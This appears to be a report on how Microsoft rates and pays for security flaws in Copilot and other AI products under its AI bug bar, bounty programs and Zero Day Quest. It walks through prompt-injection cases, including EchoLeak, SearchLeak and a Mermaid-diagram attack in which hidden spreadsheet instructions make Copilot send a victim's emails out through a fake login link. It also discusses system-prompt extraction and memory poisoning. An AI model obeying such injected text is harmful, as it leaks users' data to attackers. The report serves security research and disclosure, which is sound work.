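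### Leaks that bypass the model

The AI bug bar covers information that an attacker infers using the model, for example through its normal chat interface. If someone obtains the same information from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft uses its existing definition of information disclosure. In the 2023 announcement, Microsoft likewise treated the theft of model weights from a misconfigured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, and changes to the stored weights as tampering.

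The route can change the severity. The online services table has no information disclosure row, but its improper access control row is a fair comparison for a user's chat messages.

| Class of the leaked messages | Extraction through the model | Improper access control |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | Important | Critical |
| Confidential | Important | Important |
| General | Low | Moderate |
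| Public | Low | Low |

Losing payment data to a crafted prompt seems as bad for customers as losing it to a missing permission check. Microsoft may rate extraction through a model as less severe because it expects the attack to be less reliable or to yield less data at a time, but the table already has a confidence requirement for unreliable attacks.

Some leaks are hard to classify. Suppose a faulty cache makes Copilot show one user an answer meant for another. The leak resembles input extraction because it appears in the chat window, but the fault is in ordinary software around the model. A researcher who can trace the leak to the cache has a good case for the access control row, and possibly for a Critical rating. A report that describes only the strange answer may be rated lower, as input extraction.

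A newer version of the online services table adds a test for leaks from one organisation to another. Microsoft calls a flaw cross-tenant only if an attacker in one tenant, meaning one organisation's isolated part of the service, can reach the data of any other tenant, not just one fixed in advance. A researcher who demonstrates a leak between two test organisations should therefore explain why the second could have been any organisation.

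### Why stolen mail belongs under inference manipulation

Copilot disclosed private information in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so they might seem to belong among these rows. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists authentication codes among the data SearchLeak exposed.

An injection that makes Copilot send out a victim's mail still belongs under inference manipulation, whose prompt injection rows cover exfiltrating another user's data. The wording overlaps a little with input extraction, because an email that Copilot retrieves becomes part of the model's input. The practical difference is that an injection like EchoLeak manipulates Copilot in the victim's session, with the victim's permissions, while in input extraction the attacker questions the model in his own session and gets back something that another user gave it.

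A researcher who picks the wrong category could understate the severity of the finding. The table rates input extraction no higher than Important, but it rates an injection that steals email without the user clicking anything as Critical. The injection rows also don't distinguish between data classes, so by the table's criteria, a stolen email gets the same rating whether it contains payment details or a press release.

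### System prompts and the credentials in them

Microsoft lists the extraction of a system prompt as "Not in scope", whatever the class of the data in it, so getting Copilot to recite its standing instructions is not a vulnerability under the AI bug bar. Both Copilot bounty programs also exclude attempts to leak even part of the prompt. In 2023, Microsoft rated prompt extraction by the sensitivity of the prompt, as it still does for other users' inputs. The current table's introductory line still includes the system prompt among the inputs whose class determines severity, but the row for system prompt extraction clearly excludes it.

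The reasoning in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* supports the current rule. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control, since attackers can work out many of its rules by using the product. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer gains very little by reading the limit if the bank's payment system enforces it. If only the chatbot enforces it, a customer might talk the chatbot into a larger payment, but the bank's real mistake was relying on a language model for the check.

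OWASP advises keeping credentials out of prompts, but suppose the system prompt contains a working token for an internal database. Software tokens are Highly Confidential, but the rule covers data of any class, so extracting the prompt still gets no rating. The access the token gives is a separate issue, because a Microsoft service that accepts a token anyone can obtain by chatting has an ordinary security flaw. Microsoft rates the closest example in the online services table, a default administrator password that opens an important resource, as Critical.

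The AI bug bar doesn't discuss this case, so that rating is only an analogy. But Microsoft handles exposed credentials as conventional flaws elsewhere. For example, it labelled a vulnerability in its Azure AI Search service as information disclosure and attributed it to hard-coded credentials, according to a record reproduced by the security company Intruder. A researcher who finds a token in a prompt should therefore focus the report on what the token gives access to, and mention the prompt only as the place where it was found. Proving that the token works requires care, because Microsoft's testing rules forbid harming customers' data. If a customer built the agent that the prompt belongs to, the customer is most likely responsible for fixing the problem.

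### Harmful content

The AI bug bar does not assign any of its four severity levels to harmful content, because Microsoft assesses that content separately under its responsible AI principles. This applies to both an offensive joke and dangerous medical advice, though the people who handle them may respond to each very differently.

In the July 2024 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Paverd said the AI bug bar focused on security issues at that point, with a plan to think more broadly. The consumer bounty rules now refer to a classification of both vulnerability severity and content. For the 2026 event, Microsoft described content-related issues as output that appears inaccurate, factually incorrect or offensive.

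That description could also fit an answer that leaks someone's data, so the classification depends on where the answer came from. Suppose Copilot tells a user that a named neighbour has diabetes. If the model invented this, it is a content-related issue, even if it upsets the neighbour. If the neighbour had mentioned it in her own chat and Copilot repeated it to the user, it is input extraction, and probably rated Important.

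## What the Copilot bounty program pays for

Microsoft's award for a flaw in consumer Copilot depends on the flaw's severity, its type and how complete the report is. Type can matter more than severity. For a complete report, Microsoft pays $8,000 for a Critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, but $20,000 for a code injection flaw rated only Important.

### How the program has changed since 2023

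Microsoft launched the program on October 12, 2023, to cover the AI features of its Bing search engine, according to eWeek. At first the program focused on three kinds of attack from the AI bug bar. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* lists them as inference manipulation, model manipulation and inferential information disclosure.

Microsoft changed the program's scope to Copilot in April 2024, added Bing's generative search that October and increased the awards on November 19. In early 2025 it expanded the program from three vulnerability types to 14. The additions were conventional software flaws, so the program now listed awards for problems such as a faulty permission check in Copilot. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, from February 2025, explains that the company would rate Copilot flaws using its online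 services bug bar as well as its AI bug bar.

In the same month, Microsoft started paying for flaws rated Moderate. It advertised awards of up to $5,000 for them, but in the current table only code injection and deserialization flaws can earn that much. A Moderate prompt injection earns at most $1,000. Such awards may be rare, since the AI bug bar lists no Moderate rating for prompt injection.

On September 16, 2025, Microsoft removed model manipulation from the award table to match the AI bug bar. Techzine had named model manipulation and code injection among the best-paid types. Someone who found a way to poison a Copilot model's training data would now have to report it under a different type, presumably improper access control if a missing permission check allowed the poisoning.

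The April 7, 2026 revision only updated the getting-started instructions. The next revision, dated October 20, 2026, changed the awards by introducing the Complete and Not Complete grades.

### How Microsoft sets the amount

The 14 types fall into four price levels. These are the amounts for Complete reports:

| Vulnerability type | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection; deserialization of untrusted data | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
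| Improper access control; authentication issues; SQL and command injection; server-side request forgery | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure; cross-site scripting and four other web flaws | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

A deserialization flaw arises when a program rebuilds an object from data an attacker has altered, which can let the attacker run code. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests, perhaps to an internal system the attacker couldn't reach directly. Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's script in a page that the victim's browser trusts.

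Microsoft pays a tenth of the amount in the table for a Not Complete report and nothing for a flaw rated Low. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. It can also pay more than the listed amount at its discretion.

The October 2026 revision left the awards for the best reports unchanged but cut those for weaker ones. Under the old grades, Microsoft paid $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000 for Critical inference manipulation, depending on the report's quality. It now pays either $8,000 or $800. The lowest award for a Critical code injection fell from $10,000 to $3,000.

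The change could help or hurt a researcher whose report on Critical inference manipulation would previously have been rated medium quality. She gains $3,000 if MSRC now considers the report Complete, and loses $4,200 if it doesn't. Researchers like her therefore earn more on average only if MSRC accepts more than about 58% of their reports as Complete. The share may be lower for prompt injection reports, because the attacks are hard to reproduce reliably.

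A researcher can also report a flaw before she has a working exploit. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* provide for a partial award, and possibly a further payment if she supplies the exploit within 90 days. If she waits until she has the exploit, someone else may report the flaw first. Microsoft gives the award to the first eligible report and may pay a later reporter only for information it didn't already have.

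The guidelines are inconsistent about flaws that Microsoft's staff have already found. The eligibility criteria exclude any vulnerability "otherwise known by" Microsoft. The FAQ on the same page says the first eligible outside report still qualifies if Microsoft knows about the flaw internally but hasn't released a fix. This inconsistency could affect more researchers as Microsoft uses AI to find more of its own bugs.

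### The same leak at four prices

Suppose a researcher shows that an attacker can obtain another user's Copilot chats, and MSRC rates the flaw Critical. Her award then depends on how Microsoft classifies the flaw. If her report is graded Complete (high quality under the old grades), she earns $8,000 for inference manipulation, $12,000 for information disclosure, $20,000 for improper access control and $30,000 for code injection.

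She can't get the higher amount just by choosing a different label in the portal. For inference manipulation, she has to show that the attacker's text made Copilot reveal the chats. For improper access control, she would have to show that a service returned them without checking whether the requester had permission. For code injection, she would have to show that the attacker's text reached a component that ran it as a program. If her evidence supports more than one type, the highest-award rule gives her the larger award, so she should investigate what made the leak possible and include it in the report.

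The classification can also change the severity. If Copilot repeats one user's Highly Confidential message to another, Microsoft pays $4,000 for the leak as input extraction, rated Important, but $20,000 as improper access control, rated Critical. If the data is in the General class, the leak earns nothing as input extraction and $3,000 as improper access control.

It is less clear whether prompt injection qualifies for the command injection row, which pays $20,000 for a Critical flaw. Microsoft has used the term "command injection" for prompt injection in the first AI bug bar and in the CVE record for SearchLeak, and a researcher could cite this when asking for the higher award. Microsoft could reply that the row, which also covers SQL injection, is for conventional flaws and that prompt injection has its own row. The program page doesn't settle the question because it doesn't define the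 conventional types.

Under these prices, a researcher gains most by finding a conventional flaw in the software around the model. If she has an Important prompt injection, worth $4,000, and removes the click that the attack requires, the flaw becomes Critical and she gains another $4,000. If she instead finds that the attack depends on an Important access control flaw, she gains $6,000, and if it leads to an Important code injection, she gains $16,000.

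If she describes a chain of flaws in one report, such as a Critical injection and an Important access control flaw, the single-award rule means Microsoft pays only the higher award, $10,000. Two reports could earn $18,000 in total if MSRC accepts the flaws as separate and each still has its impact without the other. The second condition is hard to meet for a chain like EchoLeak, because an injection with no way to get data out has no severity rating.

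Microsoft doesn't explain why it pays least for the types specific to AI. One plausible reason is that an attacker who can run code on a Copilot server might reach many users at once, while an injection reaches only people whose assistant reads the attacker's text. Another is that engineers can fix a faulty permission check permanently, but blocking one injection leaves others possible. Injections may also be easier to find, in which case Microsoft can get plenty of reports without paying much for them.

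But severity is already supposed to reflect the impact of a flaw and how easy it is to exploit. If MSRC has rated an injection Critical on that basis, paying $8,000 instead of $20,000 discounts it a second time. An attacker who reads a user's chats does the same harm whether he used an injection or a conventional flaw. The hardest injections to build, such as EchoLeak, also require much the same knowledge of web applications as the conventional flaws that earn more.

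The award table now affects researchers' recognition as well as their income. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that it would rank its Most Valuable Researchers by bounty payout from July. It previously also awarded points, so that valuable reports counted even when no bounty was available. A researcher who specialises in prompt injection in consumer Copilot now needs nearly four Critical findings to match one Critical code injection in the ranking. Microsoft also planned an honorable mentions list for everyone who submits a valid report, whatever their rank.

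Under Microsoft's terms dated November 20, 2026, researchers who disagree with an MSRC award decision can request one review within 30 days, with a written explanation and any new evidence. They can challenge decisions such as severity, eligibility and the bounty amount. The result is final, so they should include their evidence for a better-paid vulnerability type the first time.

### The 100% multiplier

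Microsoft no longer appears to double Copilot awards. In April 2025 it announced that a 100% multiplier would continue, which would raise the award for a Critical prompt injection from $8,000 to $16,000. But the current Copilot program page lists no multiplier and gives $30,000 as the top of the normal range, as did the April 2026 version. Microsoft has also marked as closed the 2025 research challenge bonuses for Important and Critical findings in Copilot and several other products.

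The Copilot page's revision history doesn't mention the start or end of the multiplier. Microsoft could still pay double, since it has discretion to make higher awards, but researchers shouldn't count on it.

### Adam Logue's Mermaid diagram report

The consumer Copilot bounty program doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, so the researcher Adam Logue received no award in 2025 for a flaw in the workplace version that could expose company email.

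Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes the attack. The victim asked Copilot to summarise an Excel file in which the attacker had hidden instructions. Copilot then retrieved the victim's recent emails and drew a fake login button using its built-in support for Mermaid, a tool that turns text into diagrams. The emails were encoded in the button's link, so clicking it sent them to the attacker's server.

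Logue reported the full attack on August 15, 2025, after talking to MSRC staff at the DEF CON hacking conference. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first, and he sent more evidence, including videos. MSRC confirmed the vulnerability on September 8 and had fixed it by September 26. Logue writes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration Via Mermaid Diagrams* that Microsoft removed the ability to interact with dynamic content in the diagrams, and that he received no bounty because the product was out of scope at the time.

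Microsoft therefore accepted the finding as a vulnerability and changed the product because of it. Logue's work failed to qualify only because he had done it on the workplace version. If he had found the same flaw in consumer Copilot, Microsoft would have rated it Important under its AI bug bar, since the victim had to click the button. A high-quality report would have earned $4,000 as inference manipulation, or $6,000 if Microsoft had classified it as information disclosure.

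This gap is odd because a company's mail is at least as attractive to an attacker as the chats in a personal account. It gave researchers choosing what to test in August 2025 a financial reason to pick the personal product. Logue reported the flaw anyway, but one case can't show how many researchers tested other products instead.

### Whether Microsoft would pay for that report now

In December 2025, four months after Logue's report, Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* introduced a policy called In Scope by Default. Until then, each bounty program had a defined scope, and Microsoft paid nothing for findings outside every scope. The new policy covers all of Microsoft's online services, including new ones as soon as they are released. It also covers flaws in code that Microsoft didn't write, if they affect its services. Tom Gallagher, who announced the policy,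 argued that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit.

The announcement promised eligibility only for critical vulnerabilities, but the Standard Award Policy in Microsoft's guidelines also covers Important ones. A Complete report earns $5,000 for a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one, and a Not Complete report earns a tenth of those amounts. Moderate flaws earn nothing. The policy is a baseline for Microsoft's domains and cloud services and applies when a flaw doesn't qualify for more under a specialised program.

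A report like Logue's would probably qualify today, because Microsoft 365 Copilot is a Microsoft cloud service and information disclosure is one of the four security impacts the policy accepts, along with elevation of privilege, remote code execution and spoofing. The award would be $2,500 if MSRC rated the flaw Important, as the AI bug bar suggests. It would be $5,000 if MSRC rated the flaw Critical, as it did SearchLeak, even though SearchLeak needed a click.

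He might still have earned much less. MSRC judges a report's completeness by its first submission, and Microsoft initially struggled to reproduce his attack. If MSRC had found his first version Not Complete, an Important rating would have earned him $250.

The policy doesn't help Logue with the report he made, because under the bounty terms a researcher can't collect an award if Microsoft adds the product to the program after she reports the flaw. This gives researchers some reason to hold back a finding until Microsoft opens a suitable program, although someone else may report it first.

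Microsoft might still not pay for some attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the policy's list of impacts doesn't include tampering, the label Microsoft used for at least one injection into Copilot. A researcher who shows only that an injection can plant a false note in the assistant's memory may earn nothing, even if MSRC accepts the injection as a vulnerability.

In the policy's first months, Microsoft received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for vulnerabilities that would not have qualified before, according to ITPro. These figures cover all the newly eligible products and code, so they don't show whether anyone has received a standard award for a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

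### Higher awards for AI flaws in business applications

Microsoft pays far more for the same kinds of AI flaw in Dynamics 365, its suite of business applications, and Power Platform, its tools for building apps and automating work. Power Platform includes Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. For a Complete report of inference manipulation in these products, Microsoft pays $30,000 if the flaw is rated Critical and $20,000 if it is rated Important. It pays the same amounts for inferential information disclosure.

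Microsoft doubles the award for a Critical cross-tenant flaw and increases it by 50% for an Important one. These bonuses must cover AI flaws, because the program advertises a maximum of $60,000 and doubling the highest award for a conventional flaw would give only $40,000.

The table compares Complete reports of inference manipulation. The Microsoft 365 Copilot row applies when the attack has one of the impacts accepted under the Standard Award Policy and no special program is open.

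| Product | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $5,000 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Dynamics 365 and Power Platform | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, cross-tenant | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

Microsoft 365 Copilot has the lowest awards for Critical and Important flaws, despite its access to company data, so data sensitivity alone can't explain the differences. Microsoft may have set the awards at different times for different purposes. It added the AI awards for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform in April 2025, while the Standard Award Policy covers products without a program of their own.

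In its business program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft pays $10,000 more for a Critical AI flaw than for a Critical code injection, but in consumer Copilot it pays $22,000 less. This makes it hard to defend the consumer awards by arguing that prompt injections in general are easy to find or of little lasting value to Microsoft. Microsoft could still argue that AI flaws matter more in business products, because an agent connected to a company's customer records can do things that a personal chatbot can't, but that would also be a reason to pay more for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

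The cross-tenant bonus is recent. In the rules of December 2025, Microsoft offered a flat $20,000 for cross-tenant information disclosure, less than the $30,000 it offered for a Critical AI flaw. Microsoft paid only the highest award that applied, so a researcher with a well-reported Critical AI flaw gained nothing by showing that it crossed between organisations. The same proof now adds $30,000, which should easily justify setting up a second test organisation. Here too, the change to completeness grades reduced awards for poor reports, cutting the lowest award for a Critical AI flaw from $12,000 to $3,000.

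Microsoft 365 Copilot isn't on this program's list of products, so Logue couldn't have claimed these awards. The program also excludes flaws in customers' own apps, so a leak from an agent built in Copilot Studio qualifies only if the flaw is in Copilot Studio itself.

A researcher who finds a flaw in one Copilot product may benefit from checking whether it also exists in another. If a single report qualifies under several programs, Microsoft pays only the highest award. If the same flaw appears in several products and each needs its own fix, Microsoft treats the cases as variants and may pay up to ten awards.

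### Yearly totals and the missing AI share

The Copilot awards are part of a much larger bounty program. Microsoft paid $16.6 million in the year covered by Eckert's *Microsoft Bounty Program year in review* (2024). The following year, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers in 59 countries. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

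The number of paid researchers rose by 63% in the last of those years, while the total paid rose by about 18%, so the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $35,000. eSecurity Planet suggests that AI tools have made it easier to enter bug hunting and brought in more reports of simple flaws. The lower standard awards may also have contributed. Microsoft paid $800,000 under In Scope by Default, or roughly $2,700 for each of the 300 additional reports, compared with about $7,900 per eligible report across the whole program. If some of the 300 earned nothing, the average for the paid ones was higher.

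These totals don't show how much Microsoft spent on flaws in its AI products. In its review of the $17 million year, Microsoft mentioned AI as a high-impact area and described the changes to the Copilot program, but gave no separate figure for AI or Copilot. The accounts of the $20 million year by ITPro and eSecurity Planet don't include one either. eSecurity Planet describes AI's effect on the number of reports, but researchers can use AI to find flaws in Windows, so that effect doesn't show how many reports were about AI products.

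The largest single award of that year, $200,000, was probably for software that runs on customers' own machines, not for Copilot. ITPro reports a cap of $250,000 per vulnerability for such software and $100,000 for cloud programs. Without a breakdown by product, outsiders can't tell whether low awards for prompt injections in consumer Copilot have discouraged reports, or whether Microsoft receives so many that it doesn't need to pay more.

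## Zero Day Quest and the temporary Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty

Zero Day Quest is a hacking contest in which Microsoft pays more than usual for flaws in its cloud and AI products. Microsoft has held it twice, in 2025 and 2026. As part of the second contest, it ran a 30-day bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has no permanent bounty program of its own.

### An open challenge, then an invited event

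Each edition began with a two-month research challenge that anyone could enter. Researchers reported flaws under five existing bounty programs: Copilot (the consumer product), Azure, Identity, M365, and Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. MSRC judged the reports under those programs' rules and added a bonus to some awards. Microsoft then invited selected researchers to a live event at its campus in Redmond, Washington. The 2025 live event lasted a month, and participants worked online as well as in Redmond.

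| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Research challenge | November 19, 2024 to January 19, 2025 | August 4 to October 4, 2025 |
| Challenge bonus for Copilot flaws | All Copilot awards permanently doubled | 50% for Critical flaws |
| Live event | March 3 to April 3, 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Live event bonus for Copilot flaws | 100% for four kinds of flaw, 50% for the rest | "Coming soon" on the public page |

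The challenge bonuses for the other products were similar in both editions. In the first, Microsoft added 50% for Critical and Important flaws that let an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges. It also added 50% for "high-impact scenarios", attacks that some programs single out for higher awards. In the second, it added 50% for any Critical flaw in the five programs and kept the bonus for high-impact scenarios, which the Copilot program doesn't have.

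For the 2025 live event, Microsoft invited the 45 researchers who had earned the most in the challenge and the top ten on each of its 2024 leaderboards for Azure, Dynamics and Office. For 2026, it capped the whole event at 45 people. Researchers could qualify through their earnings in the challenge, or by having more than one valid report and an award in the past year for a Critical flaw or high-impact scenario in cloud or AI.

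Ranking researchers by earnings puts prompt injection specialists at a disadvantage. With the 2026 challenge bonus, a researcher could earn up to $12,000 for a Critical prompt injection in consumer Copilot, compared with up to $45,000 for a Critical code injection. The other route partly offset this because it counted any award for a Critical injection, regardless of the amount.

### The 2025 bonus for zero-click prompt injection

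At the 2025 live event, Microsoft doubled the award for a prompt injection that exfiltrated a user's data without any user interaction. It also doubled awards for three other kinds of Copilot flaw: remote code execution through untrusted input, leaks of sensitive data between organisations or identities, and server-side request forgery that bypassed authentication. Other Critical or Important flaws in Copilot earned an extra 50%.

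The bonus widened the gap between awards for zero-click and one-click injections. At the amounts in the current consumer table, a well-reported zero-click injection would be Critical and earn $16,000 with the bonus, or $8,000 without it. An injection that needed one click would be Important and earn $6,000 with the bonus, or $4,000 without it. Microsoft updated the table in May 2025, a month after the event, so the actual amounts may have been different.

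A researcher with a one-click attack could have tried to claim the 100% bonus for leaks between identities, since Microsoft's definition of sensitive data included emails and chats and the category had no rule about clicks. Trying would have taken little effort, because Microsoft asked participants to name the bonus categories they were aiming for. But Microsoft could have rejected the claim on the ground that the separate condition for zero-click injections would have had little purpose if every injection that leaked someone's email qualified.

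EchoLeak, the zero-click attack that Microsoft disclosed two months later, closely matches the attacks described in the prompt injection bonus. But it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the bonus applied to the Copilot program, which covered the consumer product.

Microsoft also offered $50,000 to the first researcher who could read the conversation history of a specific Copilot user, a test target identified by an ID. This challenge ran from March 26 to April 3, 2025. The winner couldn't combine the prize with the normal bounty or a bonus. An indirect injection was probably a poor way to win, because it works only when the victim uses Copilot, and Microsoft didn't indicate that anyone was using the target account. Looking for a missing permission check would have been more promising. Microsoft didn't mention a winner when it announced the contest's results.

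The 2026 challenge had no separate bonus for prompt injection. A prompt injection rated Critical qualified for the general 50% bonus, while one rated Important earned only the ordinary award. It is unclear what extra incentives, if any, the 2026 live event offered, because Microsoft still listed the bonuses as "coming soon" on the event's public page in May 2026, after the event had ended.

When Microsoft announced the permanent 100% Copilot multiplier in November 2024, it sent researchers to the Copilot program page for the "updated award amounts", and it recorded an increase there on the same day. The published amounts therefore probably already include the multiplier. If so, the $8,000 award for a Critical prompt injection is the doubled amount.

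### Submissions, valid findings and high-impact findings

In the first edition, Microsoft received more than 600 submissions and awarded more than $1.6 million of a possible $4 million (Microsoft, *Zero Day Quest 2025*, 2025). It was still evaluating some reports when it published these figures, so the final total may have been higher. Microsoft raised the maximum to $5 million for the second edition (Microsoft, *Zero Day Quest*, 2025). Researchers submitted almost 700 cases and earned $2.3 million (Microsoft, *Zero Day Quest 2026*, 2026).

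Microsoft paid about 40% of the advertised maximum in the first edition and 46% in the second. Paying less than the maximum doesn't mean that Microsoft withheld awards researchers had earned. ITPro includes the $2.3 million in Microsoft's bounty total of over $20 million for the year to June 2026, which makes the contest's share about 11%.

The submission counts include everything researchers sent in, which may include duplicates, reports MSRC couldn't reproduce and behaviour it considered by design. Microsoft hasn't published how many submissions in either edition were valid, meaning MSRC accepted them as vulnerabilities, or how many earned an award. It does publish a yearly count of eligible reports for all its bounty programs combined.

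For 2026, Microsoft also reported that participants had helped it find and fix more than 80 high-impact vulnerabilities in cloud and AI, but it didn't define "high-impact". If the label covers flaws in consumer Copilot, it can't be limited to the high-impact scenarios in the bounty rules. It also may not match the Critical severity rating.

Microsoft's figures show that there were more than 80 valid findings, but not what share of the reports it accepted. Dividing 80 by 700 gives about 11%, which isn't the acceptance rate because the 80 leave out valid findings with less impact. Microsoft also linked the 80 to the live event, while the 700 cover both stages.

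The average payment is also hard to interpret. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*, reports that Microsoft awarded the money "across 700 submissions", which could suggest that every submission earned something. Dividing the totals gives roughly $2,700 per submission in the first edition and $3,300 in the second. The average may have risen because researchers found more serious flaws, MSRC rejected fewer reports or the bonuses were larger. Knowing how many reports were paid would help to distinguish these explanations.

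### What researchers found in 2026

Microsoft singled out credential exposure, chains involving server-side request forgery (SSRF), and access across tenants in the 2026 findings. An attacker could, for example, combine all three by making a Microsoft server request an internal address that returns a credential, then using that credential to reach another organisation's data.

Microsoft's description is more cautious than that example. Kovacs quotes the company as saying that many findings showed how weak identity controls or tenant isolation "could allow" a problem in a test environment to affect other tenants "if combined with execution or network-level vulnerabilities". Many of the findings were apparently parts of a possible attack that would have needed another flaw to succeed. This is partly because the contest's rules restricted researchers to environments they were authorised to test,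 so they demonstrated potential impact without entering another organisation's systems.

Microsoft appears to have given these partial findings more credit than a partial prompt injection gets under its AI bug bar. One reason may be that a weakness in tenant isolation is already a security boundary failure, even if an attacker needs a second flaw to exploit it.

Neither results announcement mentions prompt injection. Microsoft's count of 80 flaws combines AI and cloud flaws, and the company hasn't reported how many flaws researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot during the 30-day bounty.

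Researchers may still have found prompt injections. MSRC could have classified an attack by the flaw that made it serious, so an injection that caused a Copilot server to send forged requests might appear among the SSRF chains. There may also have been few prompt injections, since the awards gave participants a reason to look for other flaws. At the 2026 live event, for example, the listed award for a Critical SSRF flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was $20,000, compared with $8,000 for a Critical prompt injection.

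### Thirty days of awards for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft ran the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Only participants in the live event could earn awards, and they had to test from a work or school account. The scope included the web, Windows and mobile versions of the assistant, as well as Copilot in Edge, Excel, OneDrive, Outlook, PowerPoint, SharePoint, Teams and Word. Flaws in the Office applications themselves fell under a different bounty program and didn't count towards the contest's leaderboard.

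The award table was nearly the same as the one for consumer Copilot at the time. These were the amounts for high-quality reports:

| Vulnerability type | Product | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | Microsoft 365 Copilot | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Inference manipulation | Consumer Copilot | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Information disclosure | Microsoft 365 Copilot | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
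| Information disclosure | Consumer Copilot | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Code injection | Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Code injection | Consumer Copilot | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

Microsoft paid nothing for Moderate flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It said the program's awards started at $250, but the lowest amount in the table was $1,250. The $250 may have come from the consumer program, where it was the lowest award for a Moderate flaw.

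The top award for information disclosure was $8,000, compared with $12,000 in the consumer program, even though Microsoft 365 Copilot can read company mail and files. Microsoft didn't explain the difference. Inference manipulation and information disclosure had the same awards, so a researcher who leaked a victim's email had no reason to argue about which category the flaw belonged to. In the consumer program, information disclosure paid up to $4,000 more.

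For access control flaws, the event paid more than the consumer program for medium- and low-quality reports. A medium-quality report of a Critical flaw earned $15,000 at the event and $10,000 in the consumer program. A low-quality report earned $10,000 at the event and $6,000 in the consumer program.

Microsoft revised the list of exclusions on March 4, about halfway through the program, but didn't specify in the revision history what had changed. The list excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker, which the consumer program also excludes, and attacks that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". A single click on a link or button probably didn't count as extensive, since the award table included Important flaws and the AI bug bar rates one-click injections as Important.

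An invited researcher who reported an attack like Adam Logue's Mermaid diagram during those 30 days could have earned $4,000 if the report was high quality and the attack was rated Important. A Complete report of the same attack would now earn $1,500 less under the Standard Award Policy. Logue submitted his own report during the contest's open challenge, but the challenge didn't cover the workplace product either.

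The temporary program therefore gave better terms to people Microsoft had already selected. Uninvited researchers who found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot had to rely on the general policy, even during the event. The restriction may have kept the number of reports manageable and let Microsoft's engineers work closely with experienced testers, but it also kept researchers whose first good finding was in Microsoft 365 Copilot from earning the higher award.

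### Prospects for 2027 and a permanent program

By late November 2026, Microsoft had not announced dates or rules for a 2027 Zero Day Quest on its main security pages. The open challenge had started by November 19 in the first edition and in August in the second, so Microsoft was behind its earlier schedule. A third edition still seems likely, because Microsoft promised in April 2025 that the contest would return annually, called it a core part of its bounty program a year later, and was still advertising awards of up to $100,000 on its main bounty page.

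There was no sign of a permanent program for Microsoft 365 Copilot either. Microsoft still limited the consumer program to tests from personal accounts. Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program*, revised on October 22, 2026, covers the online versions of Outlook, Teams, Exchange, SharePoint and OneDrive but doesn't list Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its award table also has no row for inference manipulation.

That program could still matter to someone investigating a leak through Copilot. If the cause is a flaw in SharePoint Online that Copilot exposed, a Complete report could earn $12,000 for Critical information disclosure, compared with $5,000 under the Standard Award Policy. The program also covers supporting resources that are "core to" the operation of a listed service, such as an interface that the service calls. It would be hard to argue that Copilot is core to SharePoint, since SharePoint can store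 and share files without it. The researcher would do better to reproduce the leak in SharePoint with Copilot turned off.

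## When a flaw in a cloud AI service gets a CVE number

Microsoft assigns a CVE number to a Copilot flaw if customers have to do something to protect themselves, or if MSRC rates the flaw Critical. Microsoft repairs most Copilot flaws on its own servers, so customers rarely have to act, and whether a flaw gets a CVE number usually depends on its severity rating. If a flaw is rated Important, Microsoft can accept the report, fix the flaw and pay the researcher without publishing anything about it.

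### Who assigns the number and what an entry contains

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the CVE program. Software companies and other organisations assign the numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Microsoft is the CNA for its own products, so it decides whether a flaw in one of them gets a public record. A researcher who wants a CVE number for a Copilot finding has to ask MSRC.

The entries are short. The EchoLeak record, which GCVE reproduces, has a title, one sentence of description, a code for the type of weakness, the product's name, a CVSS vector and a link to Microsoft's advisory. Microsoft entered a dash in the field for affected versions because customers of a cloud service have no version number to check. The record shows that Microsoft reserved the number on April 9, 2025, two months before publishing the entry, but it doesn't give the dates when Copilot was vulnerable.

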